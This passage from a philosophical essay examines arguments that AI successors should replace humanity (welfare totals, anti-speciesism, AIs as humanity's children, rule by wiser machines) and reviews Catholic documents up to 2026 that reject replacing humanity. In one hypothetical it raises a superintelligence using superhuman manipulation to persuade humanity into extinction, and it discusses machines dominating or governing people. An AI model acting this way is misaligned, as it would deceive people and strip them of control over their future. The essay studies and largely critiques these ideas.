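3. Successors could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources.
4. A world in which successors had those resources would therefore be better than one in which humans kept them.

Philosophers call the second premise the total view. Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons for the third. Digital minds would be quick to copy and probably cheap to run. They might think thousands of times faster than people, and so have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. They might also feel greater pleasure. Natural selection may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. A designer could make a digital mind's pleasures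 as intense as those pains.

Suppose a hundred people each have 40 good years ahead of them, or 4,000 in all. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one person needs for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. The energy those hundred people would use could then support 480,000 good years of digital life. The table compares keeping the people with replacing them immediately, under three ways of counting.

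| | Everyone's years count equally | Existing people's years count tenfold | Only existing people count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the people | 4,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Replace them | 480,000 | 480,000 | 0 |

On the total view, replacement is far better. Even if a digital year were worth only a hundredth of a human year, it would still be better, because the digital minds would count for 4,800. So the argument can succeed even if no successor is worth as much as a human being. A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate one digital mind outweighing a human with a great many of them doing so. The distinction matters because people who say that successors would be "worth more" usually seem to mean a superior individual, and cheap copying shows only that there could be more successors.

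The obvious objection is that the hundred people exist and the digital minds do not. If the people die, they lose 40 years each, but if nobody builds the digital minds, nobody loses anything. The philosopher Jan Narveson said that morality is about making people happy, not about making happy people. On that view, only the last column of the table matters, and replacement is a disaster. Giving existing people extra weight would not change the result unless their years counted more than 120 times as much. Existing people need a claim that larger numbers cannot outweigh, such as a right not to be killed, and defenders of inherent dignity try to justify a limit of that kind.

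Shulman and Bostrom reply that hardly anyone can accept Narveson's principle in its strict form. A climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations it changes which people exist. If we owe nothing to people who do not yet exist, we have no reason to leave them a habitable planet. The principle also stops protecting humans as soon as somebody builds the digital minds, because they then exist too and have claims of their own. Shulman and Bostrom say that a simple utilitarian would then have to give them everything and "let humanity perish" once humans were no longer useful. Even an ordinary welfare state would struggle to support humans, since an equal basic income shared with billions of newly copied minds would soon fall below what a human needs to live. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has concluded that this is a good reason not to create such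 beings.

Another reply avoids killing. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that humanity should engineer its own extinction by having fewer children or none while artificial creatures gradually take over the resources. He starts from the widely accepted principle that we should not make future generations much worse off for a small benefit to ourselves, even if our choice affects who they will be. He thinks it is hard to accept this but deny that we should make a small sacrifice to leave future generations much better off. He concludes that if artificial creatures could live far better lives than humans, the good and decent thing would be to make them our successors. In the example, the hundred people would live out their 4,000 years and the digital minds would come afterwards.

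Shiller's proposal mostly avoids the objection about existing people, but their loss would not be small. Many people want children more than almost anything else, and many care about what happens to their country, their religion or their favourite music after they die. Shiller would let anyone who wants children have them, so humanity would probably survive through their descendants. His proposal would lead to extinction only if nearly everyone agreed to it. He also allows that a small human community might remain for the sake of diversity, which makes the proposal much less drastic than its title suggests.

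Shiller's reasoning also applies to other animals and to the successors themselves. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should eliminate all animal life on Earth and use the resources for artificial creatures. If someone designed a still happier mind, the same argument would support replacing the successors with it. Shulman and Bostrom also expect economic pressure to delete obsolete minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. An advocate can accept all this without contradiction, but it shows that on the total view no population has a secure claim to exist, however good its members' lives are.

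Whether a peaceful disappearance would be bad at all depends on what makes extinction bad. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the later state of being extinct and holds, with some qualifications, that all the badness lies in the process. On this view, if everyone freely chose to have no children, nothing bad would have happened. This is a surprising concession to Shiller from a fierce critic of supersession, although Torres thinks that such universal agreement is very unlikely and that a violent extinction would be unimaginably terrible. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took the opposite view and called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". But his reason was the happiness that would be lost, so if artificial minds would be happier than our descendants,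 the same reason would favor replacing us.

Shulman and Bostrom propose giving 99.99% of future resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans, rather than replacing humans entirely. If the available energy grew ten-thousandfold, the hundred people could keep everything they have now, and the world would still contain more than 99.99% of the welfare it would contain without them. A strict utilitarian would object that the 0.01% could have supported 480,000 good years instead of 4,000, the same loss as before. The proposal should appeal more to someone unsure of the total view, because it does nearly as well as possible on that view and very well on the human one.

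### The comparison with racism

Larry Page's reported complaint that Elon Musk was a "speciesist" relies on an argument that philosophers first made on behalf of animals. Peter Singer, as *Science and Speciesism* explains, popularised the term. Applied to successors, the argument is:

1. It is wrong to give someone's interests less weight merely because of a biological category, as racists do.
2. Species is a biological category.
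3. It is therefore wrong to give successors' interests less weight merely because they are not human.

Even if this argument succeeds, it shows only that equal interests count equally, not that successors are worth more. It also gives them no right to our land or our lives, since human interests would still count in full. An advocate of replacement would have to add the welfare argument or something like it. The charge of speciesism mainly serves to discredit people who say humanity should continue because it is human.

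The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended people who favor their own species in his essay "The Human Prejudice". Grau (2016) sets out and defends his reasoning in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Williams thought that nothing, including humanity, is important to the universe, and that human beings simply "matter more to us". Critics of speciesism usually reply that what matters is some property such as consciousness or rationality. Williams asked why those properties should matter instead of others. If they matter because people care about them, then humanity matters too, since people also care about humanity. If the properties are simply better, he wanted to know from whose point of view.

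He also thought that favouring humans differs from racism. Racists who try to justify themselves usually appeal to something other than race, such as a supposed difference in intelligence, and this turns out to be a rationalisation. "It's a human being", however, seems to work as a reason by itself. The Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu objected that this difference is accidental, because a racist could also treat race as a basic reason. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes work in human life, and that a fact about us can be deep without being necessary.

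Savulescu's argument is stronger here. A racist who gave no reasons would be no less wrong than one who gave bad reasons, and Williams admitted that this difference does not prove that favouring humans is innocent. Choosing consciousness as the property that matters is also not arbitrary, because pain is bad for whoever feels it, and we can recognise this without appealing to a cosmic point of view. So if a successor could suffer, its suffering would matter, and its species would be a poor reason to ignore it.

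Williams is more persuasive about loyalty. He imagined aliens, wiser and better than us, who conclude that the universe would be better off without us. He suspected that people who reject any preference for humans might collaborate with the aliens, because they would have to regard the wish to resist as another selfish prejudice. Anyone else could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a people might defend its culture against a more powerful neighbour that wanted to absorb it.

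Scott Alexander uses a similar case in *Should The Future Be Human?*. He imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet heading for Earth and learn from intercepted messages that the aliens plan to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams like ours. He asks whether we should use a computer virus that could stop them, and bets that even Page would say yes. He adds that nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

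Unlike Williams, Alexander appeals to basic rights to life, liberty and property, which do not depend on species. The same rights would protect peaceful aliens from a human invasion. Someone can therefore reject speciesism completely and still fight the fleet, so Williams was wrong to suspect that anyone who rejects it would have to collaborate. Only someone who thinks that total welfare overrides every right would have to do that.

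An advocate could reply that the case is unfair because it involves murder, whereas many successionists want a peaceful handover. That is true, and Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not use force. If nobody's rights are at stake, people who want humanity to continue must rely on something like Williams's loyalty. But loyalty has limits. A mother may feed her own child before a stranger's, but she may not steal the stranger's food. Likewise, people may choose to have human children and support human communities even if artificial minds would be happier, but they may not torture or enslave those minds.

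Shulman and Bostrom raise a further difficulty with basing the preference for humans on social ties. People commonly help members of their own community before strangers, and we might extend this priority to all humans. But an AI that had advised or assisted someone for years might belong to that person's community more than a human on the other side of the world does.

### Successors as humanity's children

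Moravec was not alone in comparing successors to children. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, whom *AI Successors Worth Creating?* names alongside him, wrote in 1994 that robots would inherit the Earth but that "they will be our children". The comparison is meant to change how people feel about the prospect:

1. Good parents are glad when their children surpass them, and want them to inherit.
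2. Artificial successors would be humanity's children.
3. Humanity should therefore be glad to be surpassed by them, and want them to inherit.

The first premise is true, but it is too narrow to support the advocate's conclusion. A father may be delighted when his daughter beats him at chess and earns three times his salary, but not if she sells his house while he is living in it. Parents normally expect to leave their property to their children when they die, and they do not think that being less capable obliges them to die sooner. In Shakespeare's *King Lear*, the king gives his kingdom to two of his daughters while he is still alive, and they shut him out in a storm.

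Parents also die whether or not they have children, so they lose nothing they could have kept by letting their children inherit. But humanity may last for a very long time if nobody replaces it, and each generation of human children already inherits from the one before. The cases would be similar only if the parents agreed that, after their adopted son inherits, nobody in the family would ever have a human child again.

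The comparison works better when humanity is dying anyway. Lavazza and Vilaça ask what people should do if the Earth became uninhabitable for carbon-based life. They suggest creating silicon successors by giving an AI system typically human dispositions and as much human knowledge as possible, without uploading anyone's mind. The successors would then be heirs in the ordinary sense, since they would take nothing that humans could have used. Many people who oppose replacement could welcome them. But this scenario does not support building successors that would compete with living humans for the Earth.

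The second premise is also doubtful, because it isn't clear what makes a successor someone's child. Genetic descent can't be necessary, since adopted children are their parents' children in every way that matters here. Making something isn't sufficient, since manufacturers aren't the parents of their products. Inheriting human culture is a better candidate, and AI systems do learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But this isn't sufficient either, because an invading army could read our books without becoming our offspring.

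The relationship between parents and children also includes years of mutual care and, usually, some continuing obligation on the children's side. If successors were humanity's children in this sense, they would presumably owe their parents something, and driving them off their land would seriously violate that obligation. Sutton remarks that people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring, but we would then need a reason to see them that way, and that reason cannot be that they are our offspring.

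Shiller also draws on Savulescu's principle that people choosing among possible children should have the one expected to have the best life. Shiller says that if an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, it does not matter that the artificial child is made of silicon. However, Savulescu proposed the principle for couples choosing among embryos, who will have a human child whichever embryo they pick. If everyone followed Shiller's version, there would soon be no human beings left, and this difference is large enough to need its own justification.

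Advocates sometimes reach a similar result by definition. Torres quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who use "human" to cover any descendants with at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. By this definition, machines could replace every member of our species without causing "human extinction". The definition may be convenient for discussing the very long term, but it cannot show that the machines would be our descendants in any sense that should console us.

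### Rule by the wise

Faggella hopes for a successor good enough to decide the future course of life. Shulman and Bostrom explain how a machine might become morally better than any human. It could begin its existence with extensive moral knowledge and a perfect motivation to do what is right, and so remain "impeccably sinless", whereas every adult human has done things to be ashamed of. This suggests another argument:

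1. Wiser and morally better beings should make the important decisions.
2. Successors could be wiser and morally better than humans.
3. Successors should therefore decide the future, including whether humans have a place in it.

The political philosopher David Estlund has pointed out the weakness of such arguments. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he imagines replying to an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor usually knows much better than her patient which treatment would work, and he would be foolish to ignore her, but she still may not operate on him against his will. Superior judgement is a reason to listen to someone, but it is not enough to give that person a right to be obeyed.

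An advocate might answer that adults rule over children because children lack the judgement to look after themselves. If successors were as far above us as we are above a three-year-old, perhaps they should look after us in the same way. But parents have this authority for the child's benefit, and a guardian who got rid of a child to use the child's room would be abusing that authority. So even if we accept the comparison, it could at most justify successors governing humans for humans' own good, which would take away much of our freedom but would not replace us.

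Alexander writes of the alien fleet that if the aliens want to kill humanity, "they're not as superior to us as they think". Willingness to kill innocent people for their resources is strong evidence against moral superiority. A truly wise being might have a justification for the killing that we are too limited to understand, but conquerors have often said much the same about the people they conquered. The victims would be reasonable to resist, because they would have no way to tell a superior justification from an ordinary excuse.

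Successors might instead persuade people to give way. Torres imagines a superintelligence that uses good philosophical arguments to convince everybody that having children is wrong, so the species dies out over 120 years. If good arguments persuaded people, it would be hard to say that anyone had wronged them. But Torres also describes this machine as having superhuman powers of social manipulation. A machine with such powers could get people to agree even if its arguments were bad, so their agreement would be weak evidence that it was right.

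### If successors felt nothing

The welfare argument depends almost entirely on whether the successors would be conscious. On most accounts, a being that feels nothing has no welfare, so if the digital minds in the example were not conscious, their 480,000 years would be worth nothing and replacing the people would destroy everything of value in that world. Alexander hopes that consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, in which case any machine clever enough to outcompete us would have it, but he fears that only a tiny fraction of useful systems may be conscious. Shiller assumes that engineers will be able to make conscious minds, though he calls it "very reasonable" to doubt whether we could ever know that they had.

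Someone who holds the total view and maximises expected welfare would replace the people even if they thought there was only a 1% chance that the digital minds would be conscious. Replacement would still produce 4,800 expected good years, compared with 4,000 from keeping the people, but it would carry a 99% chance of leaving a world in which nobody ever feels anything again. Most people would regard this choice as madness, and I take it as further evidence against judging such choices by expected totals alone.

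One way to avoid relying on consciousness is to define a being's welfare as getting what it wants. Shulman and Bostrom note that we could infer a machine's preferences from its behaviour without settling whether it is conscious. But they add that a designer could give a machine preferences that are absurdly easy to satisfy, such as a wish that there be at least fourteen stars. A warehouse of unconscious machines could have that wish satisfied for billions of years. Hardly anyone would let a child go hungry to power the warehouse, which suggests that satisfied preferences matter much less when nobody experiences anything.

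The other arguments would also be weaker if the machine felt nothing. It would probably have no interests for a speciesist to neglect, and preferring a person to it would be no more like racism than preferring a person to a calculator. People might still be proud of having built it, but it could not enjoy inheriting the Earth, so leaving the Earth to it would be unlike providing for a child. The argument from the machine's judgement might be weakened least, since an unconscious system could perhaps give excellent moral advice, but we could take that advice without giving up our place to the system.

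### Keeping what is valuable

Even if successors would be conscious and happier than we are, there might still be a reason to keep humanity. The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a more general form of this reason in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011). He argued for a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Cohen thought that a museum that melted down a fine statue to make a slightly better one would be treating the first statue as a mere container for beauty, when we should value the statue itself and not only its beauty. On the welfare argument, people are likewise mere containers for happiness.

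Cohen's principle needs some restriction. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, points out that nobody has a reason to preserve a sandcastle for ever, or to prolong a pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one is available. Nebel proposes that we have reason to preserve things that are worth caring about for their own sake, when continuing to exist would be good for them. This fits people very well, because a living person is better off if she goes on living. A possible person who never exists is not worse off for it, so there is nobody for whose sake we should replace the living person.

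Nebel's version gives a good reason not to kill people and replace them with happier minds. It is a weaker objection to Shiller's gradual disappearance, in which everyone lives a full life. To object to that, we have to say that humanity itself, or the ways of life that depend on it, is worth preserving as well as its present members. Nebel is sympathetic to including things such as ecosystems and friendships, but this extension is more controversial than caring about individual people. Torres quotes a related idea from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who thinks that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last. People who value singing, dancing and jokes therefore have a reason to want people to continue to exist and do these things.

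The bias is also not absolute (*Finding Oneself in the Other*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), so a large enough gain might outweigh it. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass 2021) adds that people who judge acts by their results can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting a thing's history as part of its value. They could then value humanity's history and still replace humanity if the successors' welfare was great enough. Cohen's principle therefore defeats the claim that we should replace humanity with anything even slightly better, but it does not by itself settle what we should do if the successors would be a million times better off.

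Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote about the dangers of modern technology, proposed a stricter rule, that people must act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on Earth. The International Theological Commission quotes this rule in its 2026 document as a principle inherited from humanism, and complains that some theories of technology treat it as a useless restriction. The rule allows some change but forbids replacing humanity, even with its consent.

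His reason for the rule favors humanity less clearly. As Torres explains, Jonas thought humans are the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility for what they do, so if they disappeared, morality would disappear from the physical world. An advocate can reply that a successor might be able to take responsibility too. If it could, morality would survive without us, and Jonas's reason would no longer support his rule.

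Jonas had another argument that answers this reply. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he said that people may risk their own lives for a great benefit, but that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole. Replacing humanity with machines that might be conscious and might be capable of responsibility would be such a gamble. If the machines turned out to be neither, nobody would be left to notice or correct the mistake. The argument would be much weaker if people could ever be sure that the machines had both qualities. Until then, it is a strong reason to keep humanity in existence, even for someone who believes that a worthy successor is possible.

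## What Catholic documents say about replacing or surpassing humanity

Jonas's argument against gambling with humanity would weaken if we became certain what the successors would be like, but the Catholic Church's objection would not. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV says that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed", which leaves no exception for machines that turn out to be conscious and good. Earlier Church documents are less direct, because most of them are about genetic engineering, medicine or human rights.

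The documents also differ in how far they bind Catholics. A council of the world's bishops, teaching together with the pope, has the greatest authority, and an encyclical is the pope's own teaching. The Vatican's doctrine department, now called the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, issues declarations, instructions and notes with the pope's approval. The International Theological Commission, a panel of theologians, advises this department, according to Zeale's *Vatican releases document on Christian anthropology and the future of humanity*. Its texts are not part of the magisterium, the teaching authority of the pope and bishops.

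The Second Vatican Council asked Catholics to give the pope's ordinary teaching a "religious submission" of mind and will, which is less than the faith they owe to a dogma. The documents on this subject define no new dogma, but they all rely on existing ones, especially the belief that God became human in Jesus Christ.

### From the Council to 2025

The Council issued *Gaudium et Spes*, a "pastoral constitution" on the Church in the modern world, on 7 December 1965. The bishops passed it by 2,307 votes to 75, according to the personal website Arcane Knowledge, which describes the text as solemn but not dogmatic. *Gaudium et Spes* notes how fast technology was developing and says it was "already trying to master outer space" (English text, Holy See, 1965), but does not discuss machines that might replace people.

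Three paragraphs of *Gaudium et Spes* matter most for the later documents. Paragraph 12 bases human dignity on the image of God, and adds that believers and unbelievers almost all agree that everything on earth should be ordered to human beings as its centre and crown. The bishops overestimated how many unbelievers agree, as the views of Page and Sutton have since shown. Paragraph 22 teaches that people can fully understand what a human being is only through Christ, who by becoming human united himself in some way with everyone. Paragraph 24 calls man "the only creature on earth which God willed for itself", as translated in *Texts from Gaudium et Spes*.

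The last of these statements, that God wanted each human being for that person's own sake, is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that humanity is a stage. If it is true, then whatever comes next, nobody is a bootloader, which has no further use once the main program is running. The statement does not settle whether God could also want a conscious machine for its own sake, since the bishops in 1965 were comparing people with the other creatures then on earth.

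Paragraph 17 of the *Pastoral Constitution on the Church in the Modern World* also says that God wanted people to remain "under the control of [their] own decisions", so that they would seek him freely. A wiser, benevolent AI that made every important choice for humanity would be hard to reconcile with this, even if nobody died.

The International Theological Commission discussed genetic engineering in *Communion and Stewardship* (2004), which Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, approved for publication. The document calls it radically immoral to produce a being that is less than human. It also calls using genetic engineering to produce a superhuman with essentially new spiritual faculties "unthinkable", because people do not make the human soul. This objection is partly about what is possible. On this view, engineers might produce someone with a much better memory, but not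 someone of a higher spiritual kind. Transhumanists who do not believe in souls will see no such barrier, and the document offers no evidence for it that they would accept.

*Dignitas Personae* (2008), an instruction from the doctrine department that Benedict XVI approved, has more authority and makes a more practical case. It accepts gene therapy on a patient's body cells in principle but rejects changes that the patient's children would inherit, at least while the risks to the child remain so great. It objects to non-medical genetic engineering mostly on social grounds. Such engineering, it argues, would encourage a eugenic mentality and stigmatise people who lacked the favoured qualities, and any decision about which changes count as improvements would be arbitrary. The instruction also describes the attempt to create "a new type of human being" as partly a wish to take the Creator's place.

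The social objections need no religious premise, and the history of eugenics makes them plausible. The distinction between treatment and improvement is harder to defend. A vaccine gives a healthy child a resistance that no human being is born with, and the Church does not object to that. So the instruction's reasons are much stronger objections to some improvements, such as breeding for height, than to others, such as a harmless gene that prevented cancer.

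The doctrine department published *Dignitas Infinita* in April 2024 as a declaration, a form it rarely uses, with Pope Francis's approval. The document distinguishes ontological, moral, social and existential dignity, the four senses that Leo later adopted. If machines priced people out of work and land, they would lose much of their social dignity by having to live in conditions unfit for human beings. Many would probably also lose existential dignity because they would feel useless. But they would keep their full ontological dignity, which is why their treatment would be an injustice and not merely the removal of something obsolete.

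The declaration also rejects a proposal to speak of "personal" rather than "human" dignity and to count only those capable of reasoning as persons. That definition would exclude infants and people with severe dementia, and could include a machine. But the declaration's list of grave violations of dignity, which runs from poverty and war to digital violence, does not include plans to replace humanity.

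*Antiqua et Nova*, a note dated 28 January 2025 from the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, was the first of these documents to deal mainly with AI. Francis approved it and ordered its publication, but this ordinary form of approval does not make a text the pope's own act. *Antiqua et Nova* says that a person's worth does not depend on "specific skills, cognitive and technological achievements, or individual success", and gives the examples of an unborn child, an unconscious person and an older person who is suffering. It also warns that describing human and artificial intelligence as the same thing could lead people to value one another by the work they can do.

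The departments accept that AI might threaten the survival of humanity and say this danger "demands serious attention", but they consider misuse by malicious people a more pressing concern. In a footnote they add that even a future AI that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature", meaning that it would perform the operations of a mind without being one. They thus deny that any machine could have the inner life that Faggella requires of a worthy successor. This is a philosophical claim, and they assert it more than they argue for it.

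### *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*

A much longer treatment, the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, appeared on 4 March 2026. The commission worked on it for about three years to mark the sixtieth anniversary of *Gaudium et Spes*, and its members approved the text unanimously "in forma specifica". Here the phrase describes only the theologians' vote, whereas a document that a pope approves in that form becomes his own act. Esparza (2026), in *Vatican warns against “tech superhuman” myth*, correctly introduces the text as "Approved by Pope Leo XIV", but the pope approved it as the work of his theological advisers.

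The Commission defines and criticises transhumanism and posthumanism in paragraphs 14 and 15. It calls the transhumanists' hope of immortality through technology "both naive and arrogant", and describes posthumanism in the strict sense as a kind of escapism that begins by devaluing the human.

Its criticisms follow in paragraphs 57 to 62. The first is that both movements begin from a negative judgement on the human condition, especially the body. The Commission asks whether "resentment" towards real life is a good starting point for progress. It exempts the struggle against unjust conditions, and elsewhere it praises medicine for improving the health of many people. But a surgeon who removes a tumour and a researcher who wants to slow dementia are also dissatisfied with the body as it is. Resentment may explain why some people want to be rid of their bodies, but it is not a reliable sign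 that a particular treatment is wrong.

The second criticism is of a perfectionism that accepts people only if they become "more perfect". The Commission asks whether, on this view, humanity in its present condition still has a right to exist, or whether some people have become "superfluous". Anyone who would let machines inherit the Earth because they are better has to answer this question, since the same reasoning would favor some people over others.

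The most original criticism is in paragraph 59, where the Commission foresees a "superior form of humanity", equipped with technology that might make it immortal, alongside a primitive humanity "ultimately doomed for extinction". It asks whether wealth, culture or willingness to experiment would decide who belongs to which group, and who would have the power to choose. It also points out that hospitals, schools and many political institutions exist because people have needs in common.

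A rich man today, for example, pays taxes for hospitals partly because he may need one himself, and because his children may catch his neighbours' diseases. If he could no longer fall ill, only generosity or the law would keep him paying. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar weakness in a state that no longer needs its citizens. Neither argument shows that the rich would stop paying, and taxpayers do fund care for diseases they will never get. But the Commission has identified a real drawback of enhancement that an individual would not notice when deciding whether to buy it.

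The Commission also complains that these movements regard religion as an obstacle to research, and it compares them with Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements that sought salvation by escaping the material world. The comparison fits Moravec, whose patient leaves the body behind. It is much less apt for someone who wants to live for 300 years in a healthy body and seems, if anything, too attached to the material world. In paragraph 62, the Commission adds that the immortal soul already gives each human being a transcendence that neither movement can achieve or surpass. This argument will persuade only those who believe in the soul.

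The Commission gives disability one paragraph, 118, and admits that the subject deserves much more. It says that disabled people pose "a radical challenge" to a culture that throws people away, because dependence and vulnerability are part of every human life. It also says that God does not directly will congenital disabilities, but that they can become part of a person's identity and an opportunity for "good, wisdom and beauty".

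The Commission does not conclude that people should not be cured, though this could sound like a reason not to, and some readers with painful conditions may resent being told about the wisdom in them. Its better point is about worth. A person who needs help to eat and dress is already less capable than the people around them, as all of us would be beside far more capable machines. If that person's life has full value now, then being outperformed at everything would not by itself make the rest of our lives less valuable.

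### Surpassed by grace

In paragraph 23, the Commission calls the desire to go beyond oneself a basic part of human nature. It considers this good when people open themselves to something greater than human nature, and bad when something replaces or suppresses the human. Dante invented a verb for this good sense, *trasumanar*, to describe what happens to him as he rises into heaven. Christian writers since antiquity have even called it divinisation. In the fourth century, Athanasius wrote that the Son of God became human "to make us God".

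In paragraph 128, the Commission applies the distinction to humanity as a whole. It writes that the human family needs a saving relationship with God, not "an evolutionary leap beyond the present condition". It speaks of a humanity "respected as a gift from God and not replaced". Near the end, it calls divinisation the "exact opposite" of the transhumanist attempt at self-deification.

The Christian and transhumanist hopes have more in common than the Commission's contrast suggests. Christians expect the dead to rise in transformed bodies that will not age or die, and Saint Paul calls death the last enemy. The Church shares the transhumanists' dislike of death, so its objection concerns how death is overcome and who benefits. Christians regard eternal life as a gift open even to a child who died in infancy in the year 900, whom no technology could help. A sceptic will answer that a treatment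 that exists is worth more than a promise that might be false. That reply is reasonable for someone who does not believe the promise, and the Commission's contrast does not refute it.

For Christians, however, the contrast does rule out replacement. In the good kind of surpassing, the same person who lived on earth receives the new life. Giving that life to a different being, however impressive, would not be surpassing in this sense. The Commission goes further in paragraph 150, claiming that there can be no "trans" or "post" that Christ has not already included. If Christ was already the perfect human being, no later stage of evolution or engineering can make him obsolete.

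### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the industrial revolution. The Vatican released the new encyclical ten days later (Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026)). An encyclical carries more authority than the documents of the Vatican departments or the theologians, but less than the Council's constitution.

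Most of the encyclical is about the dangers of AI and how to remedy them, according to the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*. Leo calls for AI to be "disarmed", meaning prevented "from dominating humanity" and freed from monopolies. He says this does not mean rejecting technology.

Paragraphs 112 to 128 deal with transhumanism and posthumanism. Leo defines the two movements much as the Commission does, and warns against accepting "necessary sacrifices" on the way to a better humanity. The warning is worthwhile because people who call a sacrifice necessary seldom make it themselves. De Garis expected billions of deaths in the war over building artilects, and still leaned towards building them. Giving way to successors also differs from fighting an invader, which a defender of the total view would cite as a case where sacrifices are necessary.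 Soldiers in such a war defend people who exist, often including their own families. Those who gave way to successors would be sacrificing themselves, or more probably other people, for beings who might never have existed otherwise.

Leo also defends the worth of human limits. This claim is easier to defend if it means that being limited does not make a person worth less, and that some good things depend on limits. Parents could not bring up a child who needed nothing from them, and friends who could not be hurt would have no occasion to be loyal. But the claim is easy to overstate, since the end of smallpox was good and did not make people less loving. A transhumanist might answer that removing one limit leaves plenty of others. That is true, so we cannot decide which particular limits to keep by appealing to the worth of limits in general.

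Read in light of the Commission's distinction, Leo's statement that humanity must never be replaced or surpassed forbids treating humanity as something to discard once something better is available. It doesn't rule out machines being better than people at some things, since Leo accepts that they already outdo people in speed and computation. Nor does it require people to stay exactly as they are, because he holds that grace makes them "more than human". Francis used the same words in 2013, when he wrote that we become fully human when we let God bring us beyond ourselves.

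Leo's "never" is firm enough to rule out even Shiller's peaceful handover, in which people simply have fewer children, but the inherent dignity of individuals cannot easily explain why. It is hard to name anyone whose dignity the handover would violate. Nor can the Church say that each person has a duty to have children, because it has always honoured priests, monks and nuns who have none. To condemn the plan as a whole, a Catholic needs a further belief, that God has given humanity a task or calling which others cannot take over. The Commission's language of vocation provides such a belief, and Jonas's rule, which the Commission quotes, is a secular counterpart.

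### What the documents permit

None of these texts opposes technology itself. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education rejoice that technology has "remedied countless evils", and describe scientific work as collaborating with God to perfect creation. They expect AI to help with farming, education and forecasting extreme weather. The International Theological Commission welcomes earlier diagnosis and safer drugs.

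The Church clearly permits healing, and any tool that serves people and leaves them responsible for how they use it. Its position on enhancement is less clear. The Commission counts advanced prostheses, implanted electronic devices and drugs that sharpen the mind as enhancement, but does not condemn them individually. It asks for a balance between "what is technically possible and what is humanly sensible". That would not help a Catholic surgeon decide whether to give a healthy patient an implant that doubled her memory. The surgeon would get more help from the questions in *Dignitas Personae* about who would be left behind and who would decide.

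### Do the documents describe their opponents?

The Church's definitions fit people who want to change human beings much better than people who want machines to take over. In its footnotes, the Commission cites Bostrom, More, Kurzweil and Yuval Noah Harari's bestseller *Homo Deus* for transhumanism, and academic critics of humanism such as Rosi Braidotti and Cary Wolfe for posthumanism. Neither list includes Moravec, de Garis, Sutton or Faggella. The Commission does add in a footnote that some transhumanists have a "posthuman ideal" that makes the two movements hard to tell apart.

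The documents touch on AI successionism several times without pursuing it. *Antiqua et Nova* reports that some people fear AI could "eclipse the human person" while "still others welcome this potential transformation". The second description nearly fits Sutton. But the footnote to the sentence identifies these people with transhumanists and posthumanists, whom it defines by their wish to alter the human body or human identity. *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* mentions machines that dominate the planet mainly when discussing films and novels. In paragraph 59, enhanced humans displace a humanity doomed to extinction, whereas the successionists' forecast would doom the engineers and the enhanced humans too.

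The Commission also misunderstands some of the technology. It expects artificial general intelligence to depend on "the future development of quantum processors", although the systems that have brought it closer run on conventional chips. It calls the goal "still far off", then allows a few lines later that it might be imminent. These mistakes do not affect the theology, but they may help explain why the theologians worried more about cyborgs.

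For this reason, several of the criticisms don't apply to successionists. Sutton can think that designed minds will come next without despising his body. He also isn't trying to become a god, since someone who wants humanity to step aside for a greater being is, if anything, too humble.

The Commission's other criticisms apply well to the arguments for successors. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to its torch, which makes bodies interchangeable carriers of what matters. This is what the Commission means by Gnosticism. Its complaint that perfectionists make existence conditional on merit applies to anyone who asks whether humanity deserves to continue. The Commission also observes, in paragraph 38, that some people present the loss of control to AI as "an almost necessary process", like a natural one, although human beings would have caused it. This is a good answer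 to Sutton's claim of inevitability, and the Commission could have developed it much further.

The charge of idolatry in *Antiqua et Nova* applies even more directly. The document warns against turning to AI as an "Other" greater than humanity, with which to share existence and responsibilities. It quotes the Book of Wisdom, in which a man who makes an idol is better than the thing he worships, "since he has life, but they never have". This is a strong argument about statues, but applying it to machines depends on the premise that they lack life. If a machine were alive and conscious, its maker could no longer claim superiority on that ground. The argument would then have to rest on the document's view that any machine intelligence remains merely functional.

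None of the documents examines the welfare argument, which holds that great numbers of happy digital minds would outweigh humanity. A Catholic can draw a reply from what they say about dignity, since if God wanted people for their own sake, their worth does not depend on how much happiness they experience. But the documents say little about what humans would owe a conscious machine, if one existed. Leo's sentence on replacement is still general enough to condemn AI successionism, although the documents' definitions do not describe that view.

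### How readers received the two texts of 2026

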